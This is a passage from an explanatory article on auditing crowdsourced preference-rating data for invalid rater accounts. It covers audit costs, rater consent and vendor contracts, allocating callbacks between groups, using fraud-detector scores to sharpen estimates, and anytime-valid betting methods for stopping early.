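The audit still costs little compared with the data. If each comparison takes five minutes and raters earn $31 an hour, 500,000 comparisons cost about $1.3 million in wages, and the whole audit adds roughly 3% to that.

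Checking every account would be poor value for estimating the invalid share. It would cost $136,000 more than the basic sample and remove the sampling margin of 2 points, but the 21-point range would remain if a fifth of the raters still didn't reply. In the example, spending $7,800 on callbacks cut that range to 6 points.

To clean the data, the developer could check the remaining 200 flagged accounts for $8,000. It has already checked the other half, and the flagged accounts together hold three-quarters of the estimated invalid entries. Deleting all the flagged accounts instead would discard around 70,000 valid comparisons, which cost about $180,000 in wages.

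### Consent and the contract

The developer needs to arrange these calls before the work starts. The contract needs to cover them, because the payment company may otherwise have no right to pass on raters' details. Raters need to know when they sign up that a customer might contact them, or many will ignore the message.

The vendor contract should entitle the developer to contact details and session logs for the accounts it selects, require the vendor to keep those logs until the audit ends, and forbid the vendor from coaching raters. It must also say what happens to the other entries of a refuted account, who pays for replacements, and how a rater can appeal. Raters should receive the same payment for the call whatever its outcome, because otherwise a nervous but honest rater has less reason to take part.

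An identity check also needs an alternative. Stripe's *Before going live*, a guide for companies that use its service, warns that some people will decline biometric checks or have a document that the system doesn't support, and recommends offering them another way to verify their identity. The developer could let them hold up a document on the call without face-matching software. The guide also advises companies to store a reference to the verification instead of the sensitive data where possible, partly because privacy laws such as the GDPR require them to keep as little as they can. After the complaints against Scale AI, a developer has good reason to keep a record that an account passed rather than copies of passports.

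The contract could make the call a condition of further work, which would raise the reply rate, but people who can't refuse haven't freely consented. Offering a generous payment instead is slower but fairer, and the developer should accept that it will probably leave more accounts unresolved.

### Dividing the checks between groups

The split of 200 and 400 was a guess, and a standard rule from survey statistics shows how good it was. The number of checks in each group should be proportional to

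share of entries × √(p(1 − p)) / √(cost per check),

where p is the group's invalid share. A group deserves more checks if it is large, if its accounts vary a lot, or if they are cheap to check. With equal costs and the shares from the audit, the flagged group gets 0.2 × 0.458 = 0.092 and the other 0.8 × 0.156 = 0.125. That means 254 flagged accounts and 346 others.

The developer didn't know these shares beforehand, but a rough guess would have been enough. If it had expected 10% and 1%, the rule would have given 258 and 342. The exact split also matters little, since any number of flagged accounts between 200 and 300 gives a margin of about 2.0 points. Dividing the 600 in proportion to entries (120 and 480) gives 2.3.

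*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends this rule from groups to single items. The method uses the checks so far to estimate how unpredictable each item's true label is, and gives less predictable items a higher chance of selection. Every item keeps some minimum chance, so the weights never become extreme.

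In a simulation with three AI judges, this reduced the number of human checks by about 10% compared with choosing items uniformly. Choosing the items on which the judges were unsure gave almost no improvement, and choosing those on which they disagreed was markedly worse than choosing uniformly. The simulation suggests that a developer should use completed calls to find out where the uncertainty is before deciding which accounts to call next, rather than assume that it is in the accounts on which its detectors disagree.

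### Using cheap scores to sharpen the estimate

The developer's fraud software gives each of the 4,000 accounts a score, including the 3,400 that nobody calls. Those scores can improve the estimate even if they are badly wrong on average:

estimate = average score over all entries + average of (result of the check − score) over the checked accounts.

Suppose the software's scores are far too high, averaging 20% across the dataset. In the checked accounts, with the proper weights, the average score is 19.5% and the invalid share is 8%. The estimate is 20 + (8 − 19.5), or 8.5%. The exaggeration is in both average scores, so it cancels out, leaving only the half point by which the sample happened to score lower than the whole dataset.

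How much this helps depends on the correlation r between scores and results within each group. With the best weight on the scores, the margin of error is multiplied by √(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 2.0 to 1.7 points, the same reduction as doing a third more checks. A correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by only 2%. The developer has already used some of the software's information to form the two groups, so the scores will probably add little within each group.

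Gao and colleagues use AI judges' scores in this way and prove that their interval stays valid however biased the judges are, because its validity depends on choosing the items to check at random. Bad scores only widen the interval. This is a much safer way to use a detector than correcting its raw count, which requires knowing its error rates.

### Stopping early

If the developer uses an ordinary 95% interval and stops the calls as soon as the results look good, perhaps three weeks in, bad data gets extra chances to pass, just as it does when the developer extends a failed sample.

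A betting scheme avoids this problem. Suppose the developer draws accounts with chances proportional to their entries from the whole dataset and wants to show that under 5% of it is invalid. It starts with an imaginary pot of 1. Each time it confirms an account, it multiplies the pot by 1.04, and each time it refutes one, by 0.24. If exactly 5% of the data were invalid, the pot would on average stay the same:

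0.95 × 1.04 + 0.05 × 0.24 = 1.

With a higher invalid share, the pot would shrink on average. A pot that starts at 1 in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So the developer can look after every call and stop as soon as the pot reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the data. The flexibility costs some extra checks:

| Accounts refuted | Checks needed with betting | Checks in a plan fixed beforehand |
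|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 59 |
| 1 | 114 | 93 |
| 2 | 152 | 124 |

In return, the developer can move down the table as refuted accounts turn up, instead of choosing a row in advance. If 1% of a dataset were invalid, the developer would typically finish the audit after around 120 calls.

Gao and colleagues run such bets against every possible value of the rate at once. The values whose pots haven't reached 20 form an interval that stays valid whenever the auditor stops. They tested the method on 10,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often an AI model agreed with the human voter. The actual rate was about 62%. Their method needed about 870 human labels on average to get an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best competing method that also allows early stopping needed about 1,100.

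A developer who analyzed the results only once could have gotten an interval of the same width from a simple random sample of about 360. Stopping early therefore suits an audit whose answer may be obvious, such as one of a dataset that is nearly clean or full of rented accounts. A precise estimate of a rate like 8% requires a smaller sample if the sample size is fixed beforehand.

The method also assumes that every check gives the right answer, but interviews can be wrong. Slow replies are another problem. Honest raters may answer within a day while people who rented out their accounts stall, so a developer that updated its pot after each reply would see the good results first and stop too soon. It should call accounts in random order and count them in that order, waiting until each account's last callback and treating any still unresolved as refuted. Under that rule, the dataset in the example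 would never come close to passing.
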